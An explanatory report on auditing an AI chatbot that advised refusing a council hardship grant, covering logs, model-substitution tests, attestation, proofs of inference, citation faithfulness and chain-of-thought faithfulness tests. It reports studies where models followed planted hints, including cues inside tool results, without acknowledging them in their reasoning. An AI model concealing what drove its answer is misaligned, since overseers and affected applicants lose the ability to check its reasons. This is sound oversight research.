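A server handles several people's requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Other people's questions can alter the caseworker's answer, and the caseworker's own record would not show it. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for its own serving software. That software also accepts a seed, a number that makes random sampling repeatable.

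The choice of serving software has a larger effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran the same weights at temperature 0 on the same hardware, using five popular serving programs and a reference program. One small reasoning model scored 78% on a set of 1,319 school maths problems with the reference program and 62% with Ollama, and its answers differed between the two on more than 360 problems. The grant record therefore has a serious gap where it lists the serving software as "Not disclosed by the provider".

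The model may also have changed since the refusal. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts for which a model's two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens starts producing only one. They checked 53 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers' programs send requests) once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter model went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint, which a council could easily afford.

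Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to one Claude model. They also cite three incidents that year in which altered system instructions reached the Grok chatbot on X.

A replay is still useful if the auditor treats it as a sample. Running the grant case 100 times without the missing page and 100 times with it would show whether the page usually changes the advice, but only the stored output can show exactly what happened at 10:02.

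### Making the log tamper-evident

The stored output is weak evidence if the council could have edited it after the complaint. A tamper-evident log uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that anyone can recompute from a text. The council calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

A toy version, small enough to check by hand, computes each entry's hash by adding the entry's main number to 7 times the previous hash, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder.

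| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank statement shows savings of 6,200 | 6,200 leaves a remainder of | 89 |
| 2. The chatbot advises refusal, citing the limit of 6,000 | 6,000 + 7 × 89 = 6,623, which leaves | 27 |
| 3. The caseworker refuses the grant at 10:15 | 1,015 + 7 × 27 = 1,204, which leaves | 40 |

Suppose somebody at the council later changes 6,200 to 6,700, so that the applicant would be over the limit even without the 500 back-payment. The first hash should now be 7, but the log has 89. The forger can replace 89 with 7, but must then change the second hash to 35 and the third to 96. Anybody who wrote down the original third hash, 40, can tell that the log has changed.

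With only 97 possible hashes, a forger could quickly find an edit that kept the hash at 40. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

A digital signature shows who approved a hash. The council signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The council could still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, because it has the private key. It therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as its auditor. The council can still alter entries made since it last sent a hash, and the chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start.

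*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design that spreads this job among many parties, using a public ledger for audits of reasoning traces. Each auditor submits a hash of their vote before revealing it, so nobody can change their vote after seeing the others. The ledger holds the votes and outcomes, while the reasoning stays elsewhere. This design makes sense when no single auditor has everyone's trust, so a council with an independent auditor probably doesn't need it.

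### Testing for a substituted model

A tamper-evident log preserves the provider's statement about which model ran, even if that statement is false. Providers have a financial motive to send some requests to a cheaper model.

Some resellers appear to do this. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They sent crafted questions to 24 endpoints from three such services and compared the answers with the official models' typical responses. Eleven endpoints failed the comparison. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing the comparison supports a model's identity but does not prove it. Their sample also provides little evidence about mainstream providers.

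The obvious tests of which model ran are weak. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that asking a model its name could at best reveal its family, and that a line in the system instructions could often make it give a false name. Trained classifiers did no better than guessing when distinguishing a model from a version compressed to save money. A stronger test compared whole sets of answers, but it became useless when the compressed version supplied only a fifth of them. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

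Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, improve on these tests by asking how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. The auditor runs a local copy of that model and works out each token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. The score for an answer is

*z* = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √Σ(variance of surprisal)

Suppose an answer has three tokens with surprisals of 2, 1 and 7, and the model's own answers would average 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The excess is 1 + 0.5 + 5.5 = 7. If the variances add up to 4, *z* is 7 ÷ √4 = 3.5.

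Honest providers use different settings, which can make every answer a little more or less surprising. The auditor corrects for this by choosing a single temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. With a substitute model, some individual answers still stand out after this correction, so the auditor counts the scores above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and this threshold ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

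An audit of 200 requests took less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 7%. When a different model supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test did worst at detecting the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. On long answers, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. The test also nearly always flagged one provider on long answers because of system instructions that the provider openly added.

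This method doesn't require the auditor to trust the provider, but it does require the promised model's weights, so it can't work on closed models. Mei and colleagues audited models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, while Cai and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion. All these tests use a batch of answers, so an alarm would give the council a reason to question its provider but would not show which model advised on the hardship grant.

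### Attestation by secure hardware

Evidence about a single answer requires the provider's cooperation. One option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation then works in three steps:

1. The hardware hashes the software as it loads, and that software hashes the model's weights.
2. The processor signs the result with a key that its manufacturer built in.
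3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones for the promised model.

The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty. Someone must also confirm that the published hashes belong to the right model and that the software does what it should, which is difficult if the software is secret.

The protection slows the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. Output fell by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider operates. Google already attests its servers for a service called Private AI Compute, according to noze, and releases credentials only to machines that match its "internal reference values". A council would need access to such values to make the comparison itself.

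Noze also reports that Nvidia's documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the scope of the protection. This matters because a dishonest provider has physical access to its own machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published such an attack, TEE.fail, which used an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory to extract attestation keys. A provider with one of these keys could sign a false statement about what it ran. Attestation therefore protects the council well against careless providers and quiet cost-cutting, but less well against a provider determined to cheat.

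### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a hash-like value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. After each answer, it produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to this input, gave this output. The proof method expresses the computation as equations and tests them at points the provider could not choose in advance, so a false result has a negligible chance of passing. Anyone can check the finished proof without exchanging messages with the provider.

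Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the method as a defence against secret substitution by a routing service and against attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

Until recently, proving a model's output took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. Another took 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved whole answers from two small models, GPT-2 at 174 tokens a minute and Gemma 3 at 86. Checking a proof took under 4 seconds.

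The latest figures are far better. In August 2026 the company Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November, reached 110 tokens a second on one H100 with the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, so its inference is easier to prove than its size suggests. Hardware and conditions varied too much between systems for these numbers to measure progress exactly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a design meant to handle the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3.

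Proofs still add a large overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's at 70 to 95 times. If the price rose by the same factor, an answer that costs one cent would cost 70 to 95 cents with a proof. That might be acceptable for a decision to refuse a grant, but not for every question a caseworker types.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a faster but less certain alternative to a full proof. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, and the customer inspects one path through them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. The inspection can miss errors outside that path.

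Full proofs also have weak points. Attestable rounds part of the model's arithmetic to 8-bit whole numbers, so it proves a slightly different computation from the original model's. Noze adds that the company had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not check its security claims. A proof of the model's computation also doesn't cover the search tool that fetched the rulebook, unless the designers extend the proof to include it.

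In the grant applicant's case, a flawless proof would have established that the promised model received a bank statement and 13 pages of rules and then advised refusal. This would not have helped the applicant, because the refusal was still wrong. A proof, an attestation or a perfect log can show that a computation ran, but none of them is evidence that the reasons for its result were good.

### What a fuller log costs in privacy

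The record that would expose the council's mistake also contains a bank statement, which can reveal where the applicant shops, who sends them money and, through the benefit payment, that they may be disabled. A log of which documents caseworkers opened, and for how long, can help judge whether they reviewed the advice, but a manager could also use it to rank them by speed.

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A minimal log would satisfy that principle but disadvantage the applicant, because without the list of documents nobody could show that the chatbot never received the rule. It is probably better to keep a full record, restrict who can read it, and delete it once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

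The council can delete documents without altering the log, because the chain needs to hold only hashes. It can keep the bank statement in the applicant's file and delete it on schedule, and the remaining hashes will still link together. It should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise somebody could hash every savings figure from 0 to 10,000 and see which one matched. Deleting the random number along with the document prevents anyone from testing guesses this way later.

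The provider may also hold a copy. Many providers promise "zero data retention", meaning that they won't keep customers' requests, but Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the software enforces this. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests sent under that promise. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. Cai and colleagues note that secure hardware can also keep prompts private if it is configured correctly.

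The council can reduce the risk further by leaving out details the chatbot doesn't need, such as the applicant's name and address and the names of the shops on the statement. But the chatbot needs the name of whoever paid in the 500. If a redaction tool removed "benefits office" to protect the applicant, it would also remove the clue that they qualify.

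## Showing which sources shaped an answer

Suppose the council's chatbot had ended its advice with a link to page 4 of the rulebook, which sets the savings limit. A reader could take that link to mean three different things:

- **The source exists.** The rulebook has a page 4, and the chatbot received it.
- **The source supports the sentence.** Page 4 does give the limit as 6,000.
- **The model relied on the source.** The page helped to produce the advice, and the model did not simply repeat a limit it had learned in training.

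*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which describes an AI system for sustainable finance, calls these conditions existence, support and causality, and counts a citation as faithful only if it meets all three. A caseworker can check the first two by opening the page. Reliance is harder to check because it depends on what happened inside the model. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) suggests changing the relevant information in the cited document and seeing whether the model changes its statement or turns to other evidence. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a search tool fetches documents for the model to read before it answers.)

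### Whether the source exists

Chatbots sometimes cite web pages that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. To distinguish invented links from pages that had gone offline, they looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure the systems invented 3–13% of their links, although some of these may have pointed to real pages that the archive never saved.

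Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with web search. Most of this difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, lower figure. In conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, only 1–2% of cited links were invented.

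This problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links in their final answers fell below 1%. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. The council's task is even simpler, because its chatbot should cite only the council's own documents. Ordinary software can compare each citation with the provenance record and reject any that refers to a document the chatbot never received.

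### Whether the source supports the sentence

A sentence can contain several facts, and a source may support only some of them, so the tool that Lucas and colleagues built checks an answer claim by claim.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) applies this method to the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. A language model first split each summary into single-fact claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone. It then compared each claim with the full text of every page the summary cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

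| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports the claim, but in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels together cover 11.0% of the claims.

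Human reviewers checked both steps. In a sample of 100 summaries, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model missed 273 other facts, about 17% of those present. The method can't flag an unsupported fact that the first step misses. The labels were more reliable, matching the reviewers' judgement in 98 of 100 sampled cases. Both errors favoured the summary.

Suppose the chatbot in the grant case had written, "The applicant's savings of 6,200 are over the limit of 6,000, and every deposit counts towards the limit." That sentence contains four claims: the savings figure, the limit, the comparison and the statement about deposits. The chatbot's documents support the first three. The fourth isn't in any of the 13 rulebook pages it received, so that claim would get the label "omitted" and the answer would score 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.

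The chatbot's actual advice would still get full marks, because it didn't state this assumption. The check would be more useful if the council required the chatbot to say which deposits it counted and to cite a rule for counting them, because the mistake would then appear as a claim without a source.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

In one of the largest tests of how chatbots cite news, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems.

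Estimates of how well cited pages support Google's AI Overviews vary widely. Oumi, an AI company, tested the Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. It checked whether each answer was correct and whether the cited pages supported every sentence in it. Accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

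This result is compatible with the 11% in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, because Oumi's figure counts whole answers and the 11% counts claims. If an answer had seven claims and each had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be

1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.56

Health questions produced worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but this advice was not in any of the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues note that the research behind the 11% figure used much simpler questions and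 a different checking model.

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research reports by 14 models. For the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. More searching reduced support. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may understate support, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it wasn't meant to cover them.

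The problem persists in newer models. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems the same research papers and asked whether anyone had already studied particular questions. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that having a system check its own claims is useful, as long as somebody reviews the ones it rejects.

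Citations can also leave sources out. Amani and colleagues found that 14–53% of the claims made by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. Roughly another 15–20% matched no retrieved page at all. A match does not prove that the model used the page, since the model may have learned the same fact in training.

### Removing a source to test reliance

A more direct way to test reliance is to remove a source and run the model again. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) applies this test to the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model received ten documents, correctly answered yes, and cited the two that contained the evidence, so its citations were perfect by the usual standards.

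Faizan and Alharthi then removed each document in turn and scored the effect:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Removing one of the two cited documents had comparatively little effect. Seven documents that the model had not cited scored as influential.

This case shows that a list of citations and a removal test can disagree, but it probably exaggerates the influence of the uncited documents. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document changed nearly all the words in the answer. The meaning may have stayed the same, since "Yes" and "Both were American" can answer the same question without sharing a word. A document also usually counted as influential if it scored above the median for its question, which includes about half the documents whatever the size of their effects. The model was small (3 billion parameters), and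 the main test of 7,405 questions did not include removals because they would have taken about eleven runs per question.

The council could avoid the problem with wording by recording only whether the advice changed from refusal to approval. It would need to run the model several times for each removal, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

A removal test can also miss a page's influence. Removing a page might lower the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.6, but a refusal would still be the most likely answer. Similarly, if pages 4 and 9 both gave the savings limit, removing either one alone would change nothing, so both would look unimportant. Only removing both would show that the answer depended on the limit.

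### How Filtered Decision Logs work

*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Amazon Web Services, proposes a method that needs less computation and estimates each source's influence from a single run. The results appear in a Filtered Decision Log, a panel beside the chatbot's answer with a short rationale, a ranked list of the evidence, and a label showing how relevant each item was.

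The method uses two separate pipelines. In the first, a language model calls tools such as databases and search engines, reasons about the results and writes an answer, while software records each step. The second pipeline starts from that record and does the following:

1. It finds every tool result and the reasoning steps above it in the record.
2. It converts the tool results, reasoning steps and final answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
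3. It calculates four signals for each tool result and combines them into a score.
4. It ranks the results by score and labels them.

The second pipeline always produces the same scores from the same record. It doesn't use a text-generating model or ask the chatbot which sources mattered. Anbalagan and colleagues compare this to a financial audit, in which the auditor examines the receipts instead of relying on the company's account of its transactions.

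Three of the signals depend on how similar two embeddings are. Two texts with closely related meanings have a similarity near 1.

| Signal | How the pipeline calculates it | Default weight | Weight if there are no reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer similarity | Similarity between the source and the final answer | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average relevance | Average similarity between the source and the reasoning steps | 0.30 | 0 |
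| Persistence | Share of reasoning steps whose similarity to the source is above 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Directness | 1 ÷ (1 + number of reasoning steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The score is the sum of each signal multiplied by its weight. A source gets the label High at 0.70 or above, Medium from 0.40 to just under 0.70, and Low below 0.40. The pipeline scores each source separately, so the scores do not add up to 100%, and a score of 0.70 does not mean that a source contributed 70% of the answer.

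If a source looks misleading, the user can exclude it and run the system again to get a new answer and a new set of scores.

### The career-advice case

Anbalagan and colleagues show how the panel works with a fictional mathematics graduate, Alex Chen, who wants career advice. The system uses five sources. Chen's social media activity suggests an interest in public policy, while the academic record and project portfolio point towards work with numbers. The other two sources are a personality assessment and job market data. The system recommends that Chen become a policy analyst.

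The social media profile ranks first. It has an answer similarity of 0.68 and a directness of 1.0. The record has no reasoning steps above it, so the pipeline uses the adjusted weights:

0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.744, or 0.74 (High)

With the default weights the same source would score

0.40 × 0.68 + 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.372, or 0.37 (Low)

The label therefore moves from the top category to the bottom one without any change in the source, the answer or the way the model used the source.

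The adjustment makes sense because two of the four signals are zero when there are no reasoning steps. Under the default weights, such a source could never score above 0.50, even if the answer repeated it word for word. But the adjustment creates a different distortion. Directness is always 1.0 when there are no reasoning steps, which adds 0.20 to the source's score regardless of its content. The source then needs an answer similarity of only 0.625 to get a High label.

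Both kinds of source appear in the same ranking. Suppose another source also had an answer similarity of 0.68, and two reasoning steps had similarities to it that averaged 0.50 and were both above 0.30. Its score would be

0.40 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 1.0 + 0.10 × ⅓ ≈ 0.66 (Medium)

This source would rank below the social media profile, even though it resembles the answer just as closely and the record also links it to the system's reasoning. The panel shows users when it has adjusted the weights, but few caseworkers would know how to interpret this. Anbalagan and colleagues say that they chose the default weights by intuition and that other settings may suit other fields.

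The option to exclude a source provides better evidence of its influence than the label does. When Anbalagan and colleagues removed the social media profile and ran the system again, its recommendation changed to becoming a data scientist. This suggests that the profile mattered to the advice, whether its label was High or Low.

### Testing the ranking

A source can resemble an answer without having influenced it. Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "not causal attribution". In the grant case, a leaflet saying that the council refuses applicants with too much in savings would closely resemble the chatbot's advice, even if the model had not used it. The bank statement, which supplied the figure of 6,200, would probably resemble the advice much less, because it consists mostly of dates, shop names and amounts.

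To check the ranking, Anbalagan and colleagues removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked source in three scenarios and measured how similar the new answer was to the original. Removing the top source changed the answer more in all three. In the career case, the similarity was 0.72 without the top source and 0.91 without the bottom one. The figures were 0.78 and 0.93 for a question about investing in the chip company Nvidia, and 0.75 and 0.89 for planning a trip to Tokyo.

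This supports the ranking only weakly. If the sources were ranked at random, the top one would still have a one in eight chance of coming out ahead in all three scenarios. The experiment also had no repeat run with every source in place, so it is unclear how much of the change was ordinary variation between runs. Because the ranking and the test both use embeddings to measure similarity, they may also miss the same differences.

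The size of a score is even less informative than its rank. The top and bottom sources scored 0.74 and 0.37 in the career case, and 0.70 and 0.66 in the investment case. Yet removing the top source had a larger effect than removing the bottom one by similar margins, 0.19 in the career case and 0.15 in the investment case. A user who saw 0.70 next to 0.66 would reasonably assume that the two sources mattered about equally.

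The tools also returned invented data, and each scenario included a deliberate conflict between sources. Real files are probably messier and more repetitive, which would make it harder to tell which source mattered. All three scenarios used the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024.

Twenty-five AI professionals and 25 computing students then tried the panel in guided sessions. At the end, each gave a thumbs up or down on whether the ranked evidence had helped them understand and trust the recommendations. All the professionals and 21 of the students gave a thumbs up, or 92% overall. The other four students found the breakdown of the signals hard to interpret.

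This result shows that people with a technical background liked the panel, but not whether they caught more errors, because the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether they accepted bad advice. The question also combined understanding with trust, so a panel that made people too trusting could have scored just as well. Anbalagan and colleagues call the study formative and propose a controlled one.

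### An accurate source list that hides a missing rule

A Filtered Decision Log for the hardship grant might list page 4 of the rulebook, the bank statement and the calculator result. All three would be real sources that support what the chatbot said. If the caseworker excluded page 4 and ran the chatbot again, the advice might well change. That would be good evidence that the chatbot had relied on the savings limit on that page.

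The refusal would still be wrong, because the panel can list only what the tools returned. The page on disregarded savings never reached the chatbot, so the panel would show no score or label for it, and the caseworker could not test its effect by excluding it. Anbalagan and colleagues argue that ranked evidence helps users notice missing context. This may help a welfare adviser who knows the rule and wonders why it isn't listed, but a new caseworker would see three relevant sources and no obvious gap.

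The tests of health answers suggest that omissions like this are common. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade Google's overviews against doctor-written lists of what a good answer should contain. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and errors in what they said accounted for the other 11%. An overview's accuracy had almost no relationship with how well the cited pages supported it, and overviews without sources did about as well as those with them.

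The council could show the gap by adding a line to the panel: "Rulebook: 13 of 14 pages supplied. Not supplied: page 14, savings that do not count." Software could produce the line by comparing the provenance record with the rulebook's table of contents. The panel could also let the caseworker add the missing page and run the chatbot again, just as it lets them exclude a source. This would work only for documents the council knew the chatbot needed. If the rule were in a separate circular that nobody had loaded, the panel would show all 14 pages as supplied, and the caseworker would have even less reason to look further.

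## Testing whether the model's stated reasons are true

The chatbot's stated reason for refusing the grant was that the applicant's savings were over the limit, but something else in the file could have caused the refusal. Even a complete list of sources would not show which it was. The council can test the stated reason by sending the same case many times with small changes and comparing the advice and explanations. Researchers do this in three main ways.

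| Test | What the tester does | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a hint | Adds a cue that favours one answer, then reads the explanation | An influence that the explanation leaves out | Influences that nobody planted |
| Altering the trace | Cuts, corrupts or rewords the reasoning trace, then asks for the answer again | Reasoning that the answer does not depend on | A hidden influence that shaped the trace itself |
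| Changing the input | Edits one fact in the case | A stated reason that makes no difference, or an unstated one that does | Facts that nobody thought to change |

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues made hint tests well known in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Those models are long out of date, but testers still use the same basic design. They ask a question with and without a hint, then keep the cases in which the answer changes to the suggested one. The hint probably caused those changes, so an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete.

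In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which write a trace before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, attributing it, for example, to a Stanford professor, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, or supposedly unauthorised access to the answer key.

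The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relationship to model size. It was also much higher for the stolen answer key (79.4%) than for the supposed earlier answer (35.5%).

These rates depend heavily on how the tester words the hints and grades the traces. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. For the professor hint, one grading method gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3% and another gave 53.9%. The first searched for phrases such as "expert believes" before consulting a panel of models. The second used a single model to judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A trace that mentions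 the professor but presents the same answer as independently derived would pass the first test and could fail the second. Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the trace had no influence to acknowledge.

Other work suggests that models are least likely to disclose the influences a deployer would most want to know about. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models followed hints appealing to the user's wishes 45.5% of the time, more than any other kind, but acknowledged them only 43.6% of the time. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only suspicious-looking hints could therefore overstate how often a model discloses ordinary influences.

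For the council, the most relevant hint study is Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, because it varied where the hint came from. The researchers asked 15 open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, for help with contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

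Gema and colleagues counted how often an answer followed the user's views without any statement in the trace that the model had decided to tailor it:

unstated influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half the answers followed the cue and 60% of those had a trace that recorded the decision, the rate of unstated influence would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. Unstated influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. A second judge model gave different absolute rates but the same main pattern.

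Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably fix the problem. The instruction narrowed the gap in unstated influence between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated influence rose for user messages.

The council's chatbot reads the applicant's file through a tool. If an old note in the file said that a previous caseworker suspected fraud, the chatbot might rely on the note without saying so, even if it would acknowledge the same remark in the caseworker's question. The council should therefore put its test hints in the file as well as in the question.

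### Altering or cutting the trace

A trace can mention every influence and still have no effect on the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by cutting Claude models' traces short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes into them. The traces affected the answers much more on some tasks than on others.

Suppose the trace in the grant case had four steps: the limit is 6,000, the applicant has 6,200, that is over the limit, so refuse. The council could alter it as follows:

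- **Cut it.** The council keeps only the first step and asks for the advice immediately. If the chatbot refuses as often as before, it did not need the other steps.
- **Insert a mistake.** The council changes 6,200 to 5,200 in the second step and lets the model continue. A switch to approval suggests that the step matters.
- **Paraphrase it.** The council rewords every step but keeps the meaning. If the advice changes, something in the original wording affected the answer in a way a reader would not see.

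*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a version of the test for explanations written after the answer. The model first answers the question with its explanation as supporting text. It then edits the explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, and answers the same question in a new session with the edited text. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful.

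That conclusion is too strong, because a model that follows any argument it is given would always pass the test. If the council's chatbot approved the grant after reading "savings of 5,200 are within the limit", we would know that the supplied argument can change its advice, but not that its original argument had produced the refusal.

A failed test is ambiguous too, because the model may have corrected the inserted mistake from the bank statement without writing that down, much as 16 became 13 without explanation in the trace about the triangle. Cutting the trace has a similar problem. A model can compare 6,200 with 6,000 without writing anything, so the trace might be unnecessary and still describe the comparison correctly.

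Some influences take hold before the model starts writing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Before the model had written any of its trace, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint, and they did so as accurately as a monitor that read the whole trace. The council couldn't repeat this without access to the model's activations. It may not be able to alter the raw trace either, because that requires a provider that shows the trace and accepts an edited one.

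Even with full access to the trace, testers could miss an influence that the trace doesn't mention. Suppose an applicant's postcode led the model to write a harsher trace, and the model then advised refusal because of that trace. Cutting or altering the trace would change the advice, so the reasoning would look faithful even though it never mentioned the postcode.

### Changing facts in the input

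The council could look for that influence by changing only the postcode. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for seven models that made decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggested attributes that might affect the decision. It then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and the researchers compared the decisions.

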